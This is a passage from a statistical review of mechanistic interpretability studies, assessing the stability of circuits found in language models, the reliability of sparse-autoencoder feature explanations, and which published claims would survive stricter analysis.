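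Their measurements of single edges also suggest that the cutoff is a source of instability. When they computed effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With the faster gradient approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. But a circuit search averages over prompts. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts is ten standard errors from zero. A researcher can therefore be confident that the edge has an effect but unsure whether it ranks 100th or 130th.

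The bootstrap may also exaggerate the problem. Circuits from freshly generated datasets had a mean overlap of 0.790, even though those datasets also contain sampling variation. Unless the fresh datasets were larger than the original, this suggests that repeating the study with new data would change the circuit less than the bootstrap implies. Delisle and Tan's bootstrap of top-ranked features seemed to have a similar bias.

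Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task. These circuits are tiny. The published sizes imply that the two year-task circuits had 10 and 28 edges with three in common, and that the two name-task circuits had 9 and 6 edges with one in common. The difference in size alone limited overlap on the year task to 0.36. Both name-task circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how much two good explanations would differ. The low overlap on the year task is more troubling, because both of those circuits matched the model on about 80 per cent of prompts.

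Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

A researcher looking for a circuit must choose a search method, an ablation method, a success metric and several other settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of these settings on GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, taking every option from a published implementation. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement says whether most of the circuit lies in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

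Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. If n_c of these N combinations give statement c, the probability that two different combinations disagree is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41 per cent of the combinations, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28 per cent. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent.

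Much of the disagreement between circuits comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1 per cent. The median overlap was 4 per cent, but 47 per cent of the pairs differed so much in size that their overlap could not have been higher than that. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

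The 27 per cent disagreement rate is an average of two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement, so their rate was zero. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the rate was about 45 per cent. This is a serious problem for an analyst who reports a small circuit and locates the behaviour in early or late layers.

The grid gives every combination equal weight, but real analysts would favour some of them, so the flip rate is not the probability that two research groups would disagree. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about half the prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Many researchers would have discarded them. The study covers only one model and one task.

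### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a control that mixed the bands. Running each of these five conditions three times in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

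Mean overlap between repeats within the same band ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. Overlap between bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Edges found in just one band were less specialised than they looked, because adding them to the edges common to all bands helped prompts from other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as prompts from the band where they were found. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

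A positive control makes this result more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same analysis detected the difference in all six.

Circuits did not always transfer fully between word-frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

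Mahale rejects the idea that unstable circuits are interchangeable. On the name task, two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But kappa discounts the agreement expected when both circuits are accurate. Two circuits that are each right on 95 per cent of prompts will agree on about 90 per cent even if their errors are unrelated. Mahale found that the circuits fail on different prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that theirs succeed at similar rates. The two findings are compatible, and which matters depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the behaviour or predict individual failures.

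Circuits can differ between runs even when none contains a false positive, meaning an edge or feature with no real effect. If two attention heads can each do the same job when the other is missing, a search may keep one in the first run and the other in the second. A stable finding can also be wrong, as with a feature for "awful" that reappears in every resample from a random-weight network. Circuit instability therefore mainly undermines claims that a particular list of edges is the only mechanism, or that a change in the list means a change in the computation.

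### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from the literature against three criteria. Shi and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model have the same chance of outperforming each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what is left is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
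- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary edges. This takes a separate test for each edge, so it needs a correction for multiple tests.

Hand-built circuits met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The mixed results are stronger evidence that the discovered circuits are not complete and minimal than that they play no role.

Whether a circuit passes an equivalence test can depend on the number of prompts. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 40 per cent of prompts, and the null hypothesis is that it does so on exactly 50 per cent. A test at the 0.05 level would typically not reject the null with 90 prompts but would reject it decisively with 1,000. A pass is informative only if the researcher also reports how large a difference the test could have detected.

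### Reasoning features and injected words

Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to words that accompany it, such as "wait" and "let". The final version of the study has the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

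In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active.

That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature is classified by its best result across several ways of inserting words. If six ways of inserting words all had no effect, the chance of at least one significant increase at the 0.05 level would be up to 15 per cent. Chance could explain some of the weak effects, which appeared in 14 to 25 per cent of features in the main results. It could hardly explain the large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which appeared in 23 to 66 per cent.

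Interpreting the results is a bigger problem. Almost any feature should become more active when the words that most activate it are inserted, and the main results do not include a comparison with features unrelated to reasoning. A feature could also respond both to "wait" and to the reconsideration that usually follows it. The experiment shows that the words are often sufficient to activate these features, so activity alone does not show that the model is reasoning.

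Ma and colleagues took 248 features that did not respond to inserted words and asked a language model to write counterexamples, either ordinary text that activated the feature or paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, and a search with up to ten rounds of attempts might find counterexamples for most features. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning would show how many of those can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, and reasoning could still be spread across many.

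### Scores for feature explanations

Heap and colleagues used a language model to explain features and score the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeatable four such scores are, using about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. One of the scores, detection, measures whether an explanation distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

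The intraclass correlation here measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that repeating the measurement would rank the features similarly. Across redraws of the example texts from the same corpus, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. For three of the four scores, the top-ten and top-twenty lists of features from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less.

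Reliability could be low because the features are about equally easy to explain. Their ranking would then be mostly noise even if the average score were accurate, and average scores were fairly stable. For three of the scores, rewording an explanation while keeping the same examples left most of the ranking unchanged, so the choice of examples is the most likely cause of the low reliability.

Averaging over k independent draws raises a reliability of r to

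$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 as good. The detection score had a reliability of 0.178 for Pythia and 0.071 for Apertus, so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws for the first and 40 for the second. Two of the other scores had reliabilities around zero, and no amount of averaging would give a useful ranking.

### Inspection of five studies

These studies report enough about their data for a reader to judge how much a stricter analysis might change their results. They are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of published findings would hold up.

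| Study | Unit | Data | Searched | Correction | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Prompt, at its last token | 113 tasks, with 1,945 test prompts on average | SAEs of 16,000 to 1 million features | Choice on validation data, score on test data | SAE probes chosen for 14 tasks; no average gain |
| Ma and colleagues | Text, at its highest activation | 1,000 reasoning and 1,000 other texts | 16,384 or 65,536 features in the main models | Bonferroni for selection; none mentioned for insertions | Top 100 differ by 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations on average |
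| Guo and colleagues | Prompt | 7,063 for selection, 1,755 held out; 11 tasks | Active features of four SAEs | BH within each task | Gradients predict the sign of 91–97% of ablation effects, probes 17–35% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Extracted circuit | 15 circuits in each of five models; 225 test prompts each | 1,324 to 80,581 edges | BH | Overlap 0.013 to 0.032 higher within bands |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Feature | About 250 features; 10,000 short texts per corpus | Three SAEs per model, four scores | None mentioned | Differences between SAEs of up to 0.44 standard deviations |

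The task is the unit of analysis for Kantamneni and colleagues' conclusion about SAE probes in general. Names such as "nyc_borough_Manhattan" suggest that some of the 113 tasks share a source. Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores to narrow the choice of SAEs, which gives SAE probes a slight advantage. The SAE probes still brought no average gain, so removing this advantage would only strengthen the conclusion.

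The differences behind Ma and colleagues' feature lists are far too large to be chance. With 1,000 texts in each group, an average difference of 0.68 is about 15 standard errors from zero. Dependence between texts would have to increase the variance about ninefold to reduce this to the Bonferroni cutoff. The choice of unit is a greater concern. Each comparison is between one reasoning dataset and one collection of web text, so a claim about reasoning in general rests on one source per condition. Hurlbert's leaf-bag example has the same problem, because all the bags at each depth are in one spot.

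The result from Guo and colleagues holds up under a very strict adjustment. Their prompts fall into groups that share a task, answer and length, and they treat these groups as independent. If all the results within a task were instead perfectly correlated, there would be only 11 independent observations. The narrowest possible gap, between 91 and 35 per cent, would still be about 3.3 standard errors from zero.

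The intervals for the small overlap differences in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study depend on how the bootstrap resampled the data. Each model has 15 circuits, which form 105 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each circuit belongs to 14 of them. If the bootstrap treated them as independent, its intervals would be too narrow. The smallest difference is 0.013, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.023, and a corrected interval might include zero. That would not weaken the paper's main argument, which is that these differences have little functional importance.

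In van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of SAEs, a standardised difference has a standard error of about 0.09 with 250 independent features per SAE. The largest difference, 0.44, is nearly five standard errors from zero. But the same two SAEs differed by only 0.01 and 0.10 on two other scores, so the result supports a difference on the first score with those examples but doesn't establish that one SAE is easier to interpret.

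### Which claims are most exposed

Claims about large interventions repeated over many prompts are the least likely to fail under stricter analysis. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five models, and the four larger ones were at least 93 per cent accurate when intact. Removing the circuit left no correct answers in 69 of the 75 cases across all five models, and at most one in 225 in the other six. Even if 225 prompts were equivalent to only ten independent ones, chance could not explain a fall from 93 per cent to zero. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. However, all the prompts came from one generator, so the results may not extend to other prompts, and other circuits might do equally well.

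Ranked feature lists are much less likely to hold up under stricter analysis, particularly if researchers calculated the ranks from tokens. Under the assumptions of the worked screen, a token-level z must reach about 16 to remain significant after both corrections. Even when a list holds up as a whole, its individual entries may not. Ma and colleagues' top 100 features clearly differ between the two sets of texts, yet none of those they examined closely met their definition of a reasoning feature. In the Pythia experiments of *Null Controls*, ablation supported only 45 per cent of strongly enriched features. The claim least likely to hold up is that the top-ranked feature is the one responsible for a behaviour.

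Small differences between methods may not hold up under stricter analysis, because ordinary choices can produce differences just as large. Suppose two probes have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91 on a balanced test set of 1,945 prompts. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.007, so if the errors are independent, the difference is about as large as its own standard error. Scoring both probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but a general claim that one method is better still requires testing on many tasks, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

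Null results need a different kind of check, because a stricter analysis usually makes them more likely. Ma and colleagues describe the effects of amplifying their top reasoning features as minimal. One feature lowered accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 26.7 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of two questions if the test had the usual 30. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6 with one feature and 20.2 with another. Both are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so the intervention clearly had an effect. Amplifying random directions by the same amount would show whether the drop was specific to these features.

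Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their null result came from a test with 80 per cent power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit's own frequency band. They did find a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but attribute it to their ablation method because it almost disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero. That explanation is plausible for the smaller models, but in the larger ones, setting activations to zero reduced accuracy to near chance, which left little room for any advantage to appear.
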